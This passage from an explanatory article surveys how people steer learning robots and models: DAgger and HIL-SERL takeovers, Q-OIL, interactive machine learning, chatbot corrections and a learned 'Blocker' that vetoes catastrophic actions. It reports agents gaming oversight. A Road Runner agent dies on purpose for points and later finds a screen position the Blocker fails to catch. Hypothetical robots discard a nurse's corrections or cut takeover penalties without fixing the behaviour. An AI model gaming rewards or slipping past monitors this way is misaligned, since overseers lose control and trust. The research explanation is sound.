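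The benefit of asking is probably real, but it may be smaller than the experiment suggests. All participants first taught Simon without questions, so they had more practice by the time it began to ask. Each method also used a different picture, and participants found some pictures easier to teach than others. Their preference for deciding when Simon could ask may partly reflect the picture used with that method.

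### Who sets the agenda

Active learning saves labour by letting the system choose what people comment on. Suppose a nurse can teach the robot only by answering its questions, which a program selects by scoring last year's trips. The nurse knows that a sleep clinic will open beside the pharmacy on Monday, but last year's trips give the program no basis for asking about it. The nurse therefore can't direct the robot on what will soon matter most, however good the answers are.

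A robot that asks several kinds of question lets the person tell it more. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguish requests for a label ("Is this turn right?"), for a demonstration ("Can you show me?") and for information about a feature ("Does noise matter here?"). An answer about noise can apply to many trips at once, but the robot can ask about noise only if it can already represent it. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, the same researchers propose that the teacher and the learner both choose examples. The nurse could then bring up the sleep clinic, and the robot could ask about the detours the nurse had forgotten.

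In a hospital with many staff, the choice of questions also affects whose preferences the robot learns best. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide the benefits of limited feedback among different kinds of people. A program designed only to reduce its total uncertainty might direct most of its questions to the day shift, which makes more trips, and learn little about what the night nurses prefer.

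If the robot never asks about the chapel corridor, a nurse can't tell from that alone whether it has learned the right behaviour there or is confidently wrong. Simon's teachers could check what it had learned by arranging two shapes and asking it whether they made a house. A nurse needs a similar way to pick any route and time, including next Monday, and see what the robot would do.

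## What happens when a person takes over during training?

A nurse who watches the hospital robot during training can see which situations it handles badly, because it eventually gets into them. The nurse can then take the controls, and the program can use what happens next as training data. Ordinary demonstrations contain few examples of getting out of trouble, because people who perform a task well rarely get into it.

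### Why small mistakes grow

The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to repeat the person's action in each recorded situation. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that drifts slightly off an object. If no demonstration covers that position, the policy may not have learned a good action for it, and its next movement can carry the gripper further away.

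Suppose a policy makes a mistake in one familiar situation in a thousand, and a task takes 100 steps. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to unfamiliar situations in which the policy gets every later step wrong. About one run in ten then contains a mistake, and on average about half the steps in such a run are wrong, which gives about 5 wrong steps per run overall. With 200 steps, the average is about 19, nearly four times as many. For an error rate ε and a task of T steps, the average is roughly ε · T² / 2 as long as mistakes are rare. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the average would be only ε · T, or 0.1 wrong steps in a task of 100.

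DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, gets much closer to the second figure. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask an expert for the right action in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the benefit as a reduction from quadratic to linear growth. The policy now trains on the situations that follow its own slips, so an error rate of 0.001 holds there too. If the robot takes five steps to recover from a slip, a 100-step task contains about 0.5 wrong steps on average. The benefit disappears when a slip can't be undone. If the robot drops a tray of vials on step 3, knowing what to do on step 4 does little to help.

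### Who decides when to step in

In DAgger, a person gives the right action while the robot keeps driving, which is awkward because the robot doesn't respond to their input. HG-DAgger, a "human-gated" version, lets the person take over whenever they think it necessary, and the policy learns to copy what they do. This gives the person direct control over what the robot learns, but they have to watch every run.

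In "robot-gated" methods, the robot works alone and asks for human help when it needs it. ThriftyDAgger, for example, asks when a situation looks new or risky. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use a driving simulator to show how such triggers can be wrong. When the car in front turned sharply, an expert would have taken over, but a standard estimate of the policy's uncertainty stayed low. On a curve the policy had already mastered, the same estimate triggered a request for help.

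Their own method, AIM, learns to predict disagreement with the expert. It trains a function to output −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for the policy's actions when they differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. An output triggers a request for help when it is in the top 5% of outputs for situations the policy has been handling alone. With expert time limited to 2,000 steps, AIM succeeded on 82% of test drives, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert itself.

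The comparison counts a step the expert only watches the same as a step the expert steers. HG-DAgger used up its budget in 2,000 steps of driving, of which the expert steered about 900, while AIM drove 7,700 steps and received about 1,900 expert actions. The expert was also a neural network that could take over instantly, whereas a person called away from other work would first have to find out what was happening. So the result shows that AIM hands control to the expert at good moments, but not that a human driver could take over in time.

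### HIL-SERL, step by step

All these methods copy the expert, so they have no way of finding a better solution than the expert's. HIL-SERL combines takeovers with reinforcement learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train robot arms as follows:

1. An operator steers the arm for about five minutes to collect some 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, usually with more than 95% accuracy. It then supplies the reward, which is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.
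2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration store.
3. The arm practises, and its experience goes into a second store. Each training update draws half its examples from each store, so the few demonstrations keep their influence as experience piles up.
4. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the arm is stuck or heading for trouble. The steps under human control go into both stores, and the arm's own steps go only into the second.
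5. As the arm improves, the takeovers become shorter and rarer, and eventually stop.

The researchers compared this with imitation learning. For most tasks, they did so by training HG-DAgger with the same number of practice runs and a similar number of takeovers. Nearly every result comes from 100 trials without human help.

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
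|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Average over all tasks | | 49.7% | 100% |

Every task except the timing belt took between 1 and 2.5 hours to learn. The arms also worked faster than those trained by imitation, averaging 5.4 seconds instead of 9.6, because discounting makes an earlier success worth more.

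The Jenga training involved no takeovers, so its result is not evidence for them. Live corrections would have been impractical with a whip, so the arm learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, while the imitation policy copied 50 demonstrations. In three other tasks, the researchers tried 200 demonstrations without takeovers. The arm flipped an object in a pan every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard. Takeovers therefore turned failure into success on the dashboard but did not raise the success rate in flipping.

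For the trained task, this is strong evidence that people can direct a robot in an afternoon. The outcome is also fairly predictable, although 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers varied the starting conditions only moderately and did not test the arms in unstructured surroundings.

### Rescues that teach the wrong lesson

Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly steering the arm all the way to success, especially early in training, because this inflates the learned action values. Suppose the hospital robot earns 1 for a delivery, the discount factor is 0.9 per step, and each time the robot gets stuck at a jammed door, the nurse drives it the last five steps to the pharmacy. Based on this experience, the estimated value of driving up to the door is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If the robot could finish from there only one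 time in ten without help, the true value would be about 0.06. Training will favour driving up to the door because the value estimate includes the nurse's skill. A short correction that puts the robot back on course and leaves the rest to it distorts the values less.

A second problem for control matters more outside the laboratory. HIL-SERL learns from a takeover how to succeed, but the classifier alone determines what counts as success. Suppose the nurse takes over at the ward door to protect sleeping patients, but the classifier checks only whether the medicine has arrived. With a discount factor of 0.9 per minute, a delivery is worth 0.9 by the one-minute route through the ward and 0.73 by the three-minute detour. Once a few trips through the ward go uninterrupted, the robot has an incentive to take that route, however often the nurse has shown it the detour. The robot can discard her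 correction because HIL-SERL lets it depart from human examples, which is also what makes the arms so fast.

HG-DAgger would keep copying the detour. RLIF, which penalises takeovers, would count the nurse's objection against going through the ward, but a robot could reduce that penalty by making takeovers less likely without correcting the behaviour that prompts them. The most direct remedy is to teach the classifier to treat trips through the ward as failures, but someone has to know about the objection before training starts.

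### Weaker results in other laboratories

HIL-SERL has since become the standard baseline for new methods, but it has rarely repeated its perfect score. In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it succeeded in 0% to 16.7% of trials on five tasks, while the new method reached 91.7% to 100%. Both started from the same 20 demonstrations. Even HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL on every task, with success rates of up to 86.7%. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that HIL-SERL failed to learn within their small budgets of 8,000 or 12,000 steps in simulation. Two other studies from 2026 report average success rates of 81% and 84% for HIL-SERL.

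Practice time is part of the explanation. *ReF-HIL* focused on how fast each method learned, and its new method reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice. At the paper's rate of ten steps per second, 12,000 steps last only 20 minutes, whereas the original arms practised for at least an hour. The tasks also differ. One in *ReF-HIL* required a single policy to grasp and route two cable branches in a fixed order, with no reward until both were in place. The operators probably matter too, since the original team knew from experience when to step in and when to let the arm explore.

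These comparisons come from people who were promoting another method and had adapted HIL-SERL to their own robots. The *ReF-HIL* scores also come from repeated tests of trained policies rather than repeated training runs, so one unlucky run could explain a bad score. The comparisons therefore don't show that HIL-SERL doesn't work, but a hospital that bought such a system could not assume that its own staff would get 100% in two hours.

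### How people really intervene

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied the takeovers themselves. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers also trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its action values to judge every move.

People tended to step in when progress had stalled. Progress over the preceding steps helped distinguish the moments when they took over from those when they didn't, but the quality of the robot's latest action hardly did. In held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress caught 61% of takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers. The protocol may partly explain the finding, since participants intervened when they judged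 the robot unsuccessful or too slow.

The corrections were often poor. By the reference policy's estimate, a person's action during a takeover implied a path to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers left the arm further from success than before, and the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. People also favoured different solutions from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both solutions are valid, but a policy trained to copy both may do them poorly.

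Taking over is harder still with a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), a supervisor pauses the robot while an operator in motion-capture equipment looks through a headset and matches the robot's pose as closely as possible. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled the hands back or needed time to adjust. HG-DAgger copied these movements and did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, both at wiping a whiteboard and at putting bread in a toaster. The researchers' method learned which parts of the recordings led to progress. Over three rounds of practice and takeovers, its success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task.

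### Two estimates instead of one

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed from their study, treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. Every step under human control earns a bonus *b*. With a single value estimate, this would repeat the trouble with long rescues, because the bonus would spread back to the actions that made the rescue necessary. The method therefore keeps two estimates:

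- task estimate: Q_task(s, a) = r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)
- optimistic estimate: Q_opt(s, a) = r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Here *r* is the task reward, γ is the discount factor, *s′* is the next situation and *a′* is the policy's action there. When the robot acts alone, *b* is zero. The policy follows the optimistic estimate, but the future value in both estimates comes from the task estimate, which contains no bonuses.

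Suppose the robot drives up to the jammed door, the nurse takes over for one step with a bonus of 0.5, and the task estimate after that step is 0.4. With γ = 0.9, the nurse's step gets an optimistic value of 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86. Under a single estimate, driving up to the door would be worth 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.77. Under Q-OIL, it is worth only 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32. The bonus gives the robot a reason to try what the nurse did at the door, but no reason to go there to be rescued. As takeovers become a smaller share of the stored experience, the bonus has less influence, and the robot can settle on its own solution. A mild pull towards the person's actions, with a weight of about 0.1, helps guide it early on.

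Four people supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. In simulations without the separation between the estimates, larger bonuses made the results worse. On a real arm with one supervisor, Q-OIL's success was 10% to 50% higher than that of the competing methods, with almost 30% less human effort. With Q-OIL, two-armed robots packed a bottle into a bag in 50% of trials, compared with 0% for the strongest competitor, and poured coffee beans in 7 out of 10 trials, compared with 3. The coffee result is weak by itself, but it is consistent with the others. Plain imitation was competitive when the simulated corrections were perfect, so Q-OIL's advantage depends on human corrections being as clumsy as the study found.

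As a means of human control, Q-OIL is a compromise. It protects the robot from bad corrections, but it can't distinguish a clumsy grasp from a deliberate one. If a nurse insists on the left-hand grasp because the right-hand one spills the medicine, and the reward ignores spills, Q-OIL may still select the right-hand grasp.

### Leaving the takeover to a machine

Watching a robot for two hours is tedious, so several teams have tried to automate the supervisor. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) replaces the person with fixed rules. When the arm strays more than two centimetres from a recorded demonstration, the system steers it back to a point further along the path. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the recording. The rules switch off once the arm succeeds with fewer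 than ten interventions in a run. On five of six tasks, the method reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL, but every run began from the same position.

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) learns when to step in. It estimates how close the current action will bring the robot to success, and intervenes when this estimate stalls or falls for some time. It then looks up a similar past failure and steers the robot towards a good state that followed it. Humans controlled 14.6% of steps, compared with 34.3% with HIL-SERL, and average success was 88%, compared with 81%. The paper's headline gain of 8.6% is the relative increase in success. With 100 test runs for each method, the seven-point difference could be due to chance. Deng, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a poor value estimate can trigger intervention too early or too late, and that the system may perform poorly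 on failures unlike those in its memory.

Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, learns throughout training which of three controllers should act: the robot's own policy, a correction towards a demonstrated path, or a program that combines ready-made movements. People controlled only 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% under HIL-SERL, and average success was 90% rather than 84%. But people or software still intervened in 56% of steps, so the robot needed about as much help as before, nearly all of it from software. On the two tasks where the researchers removed the movement program, the trained robot never succeeded. People now contribute largely through the demonstrations and the movement program.

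### What a falling intervention rate means

The intervention rate, usually the share of training steps under human control, can depend on who intervenes as well as on how much the robot has learned, but researchers often report it as if lower were simply better. HIL-SERL's original results support treating a lower rate as better, because the rate fell to zero and the arms then succeeded without help. *UniIntervene++* also produced good final policies, but its low rate of 0.77% mainly reflects who did the intervening. Its ring-transfer task gives better evidence of learning, because the share of steps under the robot's own policy rose from 36% to 91% while that policy's success in separate tests rose from 0% to 88%.

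The intervention rate also depends heavily on the operator and the set-up. Both *UniIntervene* papers come from the same university, used HIL-SERL to train the same model of arm to wipe a whiteboard, and report 85% success. The operator controlled 30.5% of the steps in one study and 63.1% in the other. If a nurse steps in less this week, the robot may have improved, or the nurse may be tired or have decided to let it explore.

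Fewer interventions can therefore mean better learning, less human control, or both. To find out which, a hospital would need to test the robot without human help and record the reason for each takeover, to see whether people kept having to make the same correction. None of these studies checked whether corrections lasted through later training on other tasks. Taking over to teach is also easier than blocking every catastrophic action, because a teacher doesn't have to catch every mistake.

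The modules that replace people take over for a narrower range of reasons. *UniIntervene* reacts to stalled progress, much as the people in the Q-OIL study did, but in these experiments a robot could do little wrong except fail or be slow. A nurse may object to a delivery robot that is making excellent progress if its route goes through a ward full of sleeping patients. A module that detects only stalled deliveries would not step in, and the missed takeover would not worsen the human intervention rate.

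## Can ordinary users steer a model they train themselves?

A nurse who takes over from a robot to correct it may wait hours to find out what it learned. Interactive machine learning cuts this wait to seconds by retraining the model after every correction. Most studies of it use programs that sort images or messages, because these can retrain while a person watches.

### Painting corrections

Crayons, a program from 2003, lets people with no knowledge of machine learning teach a computer what to look for in a camera image. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen describe how a user would make a hand tracker. The user paints a few strokes on the hand in one colour and a few on the background in another. The program learns to classify every pixel and shows the results over the photograph in the same colours. In their example, the first version classified parts of the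 hand as background. The user painted over more of the skin, but the next version classified some background as skin. A third round of strokes corrected most of that.

The program has to retrain within one to three seconds to keep the user's attention. It uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on about 175 measurements of each pixel and its surroundings. It saves time by looking for each test's cut-off only among the middle fifth of the values. This makes the tree somewhat worse, but users can correct its mistakes so quickly that they still get a good result sooner.

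Five people with brief training each taught Crayons four tasks, and all of them reached 98% agreement with images the researchers had labelled by hand. Finding a laser spot took 39 seconds on average, and finding skin took 5 minutes and 20 seconds. People who painted a little and looked at the result often finished sooner than those who painted a lot before looking. Users can direct a model this way when they can see all of its mistakes. But Fails and Olsen measured agreement on the training images, so the 98% doesn't show how well the model would work in a different room.

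### The user changes too

Amershi and colleagues describe students who used a program called the Wekinator to build musical instruments that turned gestures into sounds. The students learned to give cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to match what the model could do. A professional cellist training it to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.

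Changing one's goals to fit what the model can do may suit a musician, but it makes control harder to measure. A composer who settles for the sounds the model can produce ends up satisfied, and so might a ward manager who stops asking for quiet nights because the robot never gets them right. To tell whether the model adapted to the user or the user to the model, a researcher would have to record what the user wanted before training began.

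Amershi and colleagues also report on CueFlik, which learns to sort images by a visual concept the user has in mind. When users could undo their changes and go back to earlier models, they trained better models in the same time. One participant said working without these functions was like "typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". In another study, people who saw paper mock-ups of an email sorter gave about 500 pieces of feedback. Many went beyond labelling messages and suggested which words the program should use or how much weight each should have.

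### Editing the reasons

When a user labels a message as being about hockey, the program has to infer why. In explanatory debugging, the program shows the reasons for its prediction and the user edits them. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested this approach in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) using EluciDebug, which looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders.

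EluciDebug compares how common each word is in the hockey and baseball folders. Suppose the folders hold the same number of messages and "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, is four times as common in hockey messages as in baseball messages. If a message contains no other word on the program's list, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is about hockey, or 80%. If the hockey folder held three times as many messages as the baseball folder, the odds would be 12 to 1, or 92%. The user sees a pair of bars for each word and can drag them up or down. Doubling the hockey bar for "Stanley" raises the 80% to about 89%.

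EluciDebug stores this edit as imaginary occurrences of the word, so the edit would lose influence as real occurrences accumulate. If a user adds 8 imaginary occurrences to 2 real ones, the edit makes up 80% of the count. Once further labelling has raised the real count to 40, the same 8 would make up only 17%. To preserve the edit's weight, the program increases the imaginary count in proportion to the real one. The user can undo any number of edits.

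Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to sort messages about hockey and baseball, starting with five labelled messages about each sport. Forty people used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that only let them label messages.

| Average result | EluciDebug | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the words used in the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
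| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program puts wrong messages in a folder or misses right ones. During the session, the labelling group's program could use only the ten words it rated most informative, while EluciDebug users added 34.5 words on average. The last row comes from a later calculation without this limit, in which the people who had labelled four times as many messages did better. Editing reasons is therefore most useful when labels are scarce, as they would be for a newly opened ward.

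EluciDebug users also scored 52% higher on a test of how well they understood the program. Participants had to predict where it would put 12 short messages and explain why, and the researchers graded only the explanations. This is good evidence that showing people a simple model's reasons helps them understand it, though part of the gain may come from the list of important words that only the EluciDebug group could see during the test.

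The method requires a model simple enough for its full workings to be shown on a screen, which rules out large neural networks. *LIMEADE* (2020) works around this with a second program that explains an individual prediction in terms of features people understand. When the user changes the importance of one of these features, the system generates artificial examples that reflect the change and retrains the original model on them. This does not guarantee that the model will follow the user's edit, because it may learn something else from the examples.

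### Fixing one word at a time

Quick feedback can also lead people to make changes that help only on the examples in front of them. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people to improve a program that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. They were not ordinary users, since all had studied machine learning or built models. For each of 56 words, they saw how well the program did on 100 reviews with and without the word, and decided whether the program should use it.

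The average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on those 100 reviews, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 others. The improvement that participants saw on the screen therefore didn't carry over to other reviews, though the fall was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that they made their models worse. With only 100 reviews, a word can appear to matter because it happens to change the classification of four or five of them.

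The participants also had little room to help. The program already used about 6,460 words and phrases and had 400 labelled reviews to learn from. People could only remove some of the 56 words they were shown. In contrast, EluciDebug's users started with ten messages and could add words that the program had never used. Together, the experiments suggest that users should contribute knowledge that the data lack and leave fine-tuning to the algorithm. A tool can also protect users by reporting results on cases that it hasn't used to guide their edits. Wu and colleagues recommend giving users an overview of the whole model before inviting changes.

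### Can people tell whether their corrections worked?

A user who can't see a reliable score has to judge the model by impression. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested such impressions with a simulated face detector. Each of 153 people reviewed 90 images, 18 of which contained errors the researchers had planted. Some participants corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing them around faces, and believed the system was learning from this. The others only said whether the detector had marked each image correctly.

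People who made corrections rated the system as less accurate and trusted it less than people who didn't, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds. The researchers suspect that the effort of correcting an error makes it more memorable. The effect was small, and people who corrected errors could still tell whether the system was getting better or worse.

A follow-up gives reason for caution about the result. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, repeated the face task with 107 people, reusing some of the 2020 data. The abstract reports that people who made corrections trusted the system less and perceived it as less accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. Compared with people who only marked images as right or wrong, they did think the system had changed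 for the worse.

In two further experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some also edited the list of words that had led to each decision. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All groups, including people who had no reason to think the program was learning, thought it became more accurate, although it was right 80% of the time in every round. Users who feel that a model is improving may therefore only be getting used to it.

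### Controls that do nothing

If people see improvement where there is none, they may also feel in control when they are not. *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) tested this with settings for social media feeds. People were more satisfied with a feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. One slider, which supposedly selected posts by popularity but actually shuffled them, raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. When the feed did not match what people had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

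*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect among 762 people from a random sample of US households. Having a slider raised satisfaction by only about 0.13 points on the same scale, and the true effect could be zero. Only about 30% of people given a slider used it. Among those who used the fake one, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. The working slider did no better. The later study is larger and more representative, so a fake control probably doesn't make most people much happier. But participants browsed for only a minute, and even a real control may be hard to recognise in that time.

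*Does This Button Work?* (2022) examines whether YouTube's feedback buttons give people real control over a product that billions use. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, studied 22,722 volunteers who had installed its browser extension, which added a button for rejecting a video. For some volunteers, the extension passed the rejection to YouTube through one of the site's own controls, while for a comparison group it sent nothing. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

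| Control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

A person who would otherwise have seen 100 similar videos still saw 89 after pressing "Not interested". YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers, and that Mozilla had not considered how its systems work. This is partly reasonable, since someone who rejects one cooking video may still want others. But by YouTube's own account, people who do want to block a whole topic have no button for it.

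Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a much better result from the "Not interested" button than Mozilla did. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Pressing the button repeatedly removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. The accounts had short histories and pressed the button more times than most people would, which may explain much of the difference from Mozilla's 11%. So the button can work, but a user who presses it once or twice and sees no change has little reason to keep going. In the researchers' survey of 300 American users, 44% didn't know the button existed.

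### Teaching a concept

YouTube's users can reject a video but can't tell the system what they object to. In machine teaching, the expert who chooses the examples can also define the concepts the model should use.

Suppose a pharmacist is teaching a program to find urgent messages. The program misses "patient in theatre, need two units now" because it has learned the word "urgent" but has no concept of surgery. More labels might eventually fix this. In machine teaching, the pharmacist can add a concept called "operation" and list words such as "theatre", "surgeon" and "anaesthetic". *FeatureInsight*, by Brooks, Lee and colleagues, presents a tool for making such lists, which summarises groups of misclassified documents so that the expert can see what they have in common. This makes the expert less likely to build a rule around a single odd message, the kind of local fix that worried Wu and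 colleagues.

Finding errors that nobody has noticed is harder. In *AnchorViz*, Suh, Ghorashi and colleagues (2019) call a model "feature blind" when it has no feature for a concept that matters. Uncertainty sampling can miss such a gap because the model may be confident in its wrong predictions. With their tool, the expert places concepts around the edge of a display, and each document moves towards the concepts it resembles. A document labelled "not urgent" then stands out in the middle of a cluster about surgery. In their user studies, people found more errors with this tool than with uncertainty sampling.

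Machine teaching gives an expert more lasting control than single corrections, because the expert can reread a concept and change it later. It also makes the model easier to predict, at least for someone who knows the terms that define the concept. But the expert needs time and must be able to put the concept into words. A pharmacist can list terms for surgery more easily than a nurse can define what makes a corridor feel too busy for a robot.

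### Correcting a chatbot

Chatbots remove much of this difficulty by letting people state a correction in ordinary language. The correction's effect depends on where the product puts it. If a user writes "keep your answers short", the request becomes part of the conversation, which the language model processes again before each reply. The request doesn't change the model's parameters, and it has no effect on a new conversation unless the product carries it over.

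Many assistants can carry over a user's preference by saving it as a standing instruction or memory, such as "prefers short answers", and adding this text to later conversations. The user can usually read, edit and delete the text, much like a word in EluciDebug. But unlike in EluciDebug, no bar shows how much weight the model will give it.

A thumbs-down can change the model itself if the company uses ratings for training, as OpenAI did in the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The change then affects everyone who uses the new version. The person who gave the rating can't see what it changed or take it back, so they have less control over this kind of correction than over those that leave the model unchanged.

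Corrections that remain as text can also lose their effect. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, had a simulated user state a preference, continued the conversation on other subjects, and then asked a question to which the preference applied. After ten exchanges, most of the models followed the preference less than 10% of the time unless they received a reminder, even though it was still in the conversation.

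*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with simulated users who revealed a task's requirements bit by bit. On average, the models scored 39% lower than when they received all the requirements at once. They often settled on an answer too early and then failed to recover when they received more information. A user in this position may get better results by starting a new conversation and putting everything in one message than by adding another correction.

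Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. However, users can easily repeat the test by stating a preference, talking about something else for a while, and then asking a question that depends on that preference. To test a saved memory, they can ask in a new conversation, and again after the company updates the model.

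## Can a human supervisor prevent every serious mistake?

A user can restate a preference that a chatbot forgets, but some mistakes do permanent harm. If the hospital robot knocks down a frail patient, a thumbs-down may improve its next trip but won't help that patient. Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on such mistakes, because an agent learns which actions are bad by taking them. Engineers can set a large penalty for hitting someone, but the robot learns nothing from the penalty until it has hit someone or done something similar.

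Better learning algorithms don't remove this difficulty. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies idealised agents that are guaranteed eventually to act as well as possible in any world. Such an agent can never rule out that trying some odd course of action once more would bring the highest reward for ever, so it has to keep trying everything. If one of those courses has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Unless the world offers near-perfect rewards for ever, the agent is certain either to destroy itself or to become unable to.

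Practical agents have no such guarantee and can stop exploring. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether jumping from high enough would lead to flight, but never tried it. An agent that stops exploring too early may miss good actions, but one that continues may do something disastrous. A person who already knows what is dangerous could spare the agent that choice.

### Blocking bad actions

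In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check each action a learning agent proposed in three Atari games before it took effect. If the action was catastrophic, the person blocked it, the game received a safe action instead, and the agent got a penalty. An action counted as catastrophic if the person considered it unacceptable even at the start of training.

A program recorded all of the person's decisions and trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate them. After about 4.5 hours of slowed-down play, the person left and the Blocker took over permanently. It scored each proposed action and blocked those above a threshold. A low threshold stops many harmless actions but lets few dangerous ones through, so the researchers started low and raised it only until the agent could learn the game.

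Deaths in Atari games do no real harm, so the researchers had to choose which events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which usually happens when the Coyote catches it. A person could prevent all of these at the last moment, but many real accidents can't be prevented that late. Once a robot starts to slide down a wet ramp, for example, blocking its next action may be useless.

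Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Oversight prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, it reduced deaths from 5,000 per million frames to 100. This is a large improvement, but 100 deaths would be unacceptable if they were real.

The researchers also trained agents that received the penalty but could still carry out the action. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by accepting it, yet the agent never completely stopped entering the forbidden zone. This was due to forgetting: once an agent avoids a mistake, it gets few new examples of it, and later training can overwrite what it learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. The agent stopped attempting such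 actions only when the researchers switched off learning and made it always take its most probable action.

The person's correction therefore lasted only because the Blocker stayed in place; the agent could not be relied on to retain it. The Pong Blocker also worked unchanged on other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. For a rule this simple, a learned blocker gives people lasting control and lets them predict at least one thing the agent will never do.

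### How an agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent could score more points by dying. A death at the right moment sends it back to repeat part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and the agent died very rarely for a long time. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data presumably included too few images like this for it to recognise the danger.

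This is another case of over-optimisation, against the Blocker instead of the reward model. A hospital that tested such a system for only the first 10 million frames would have had good reason to call it safe.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. The retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Evidently, the original Blocker had learned from a few mistakes people made during the hours of watching, and those mistakes affected millions of its later decisions.

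### How long someone has to watch

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N.

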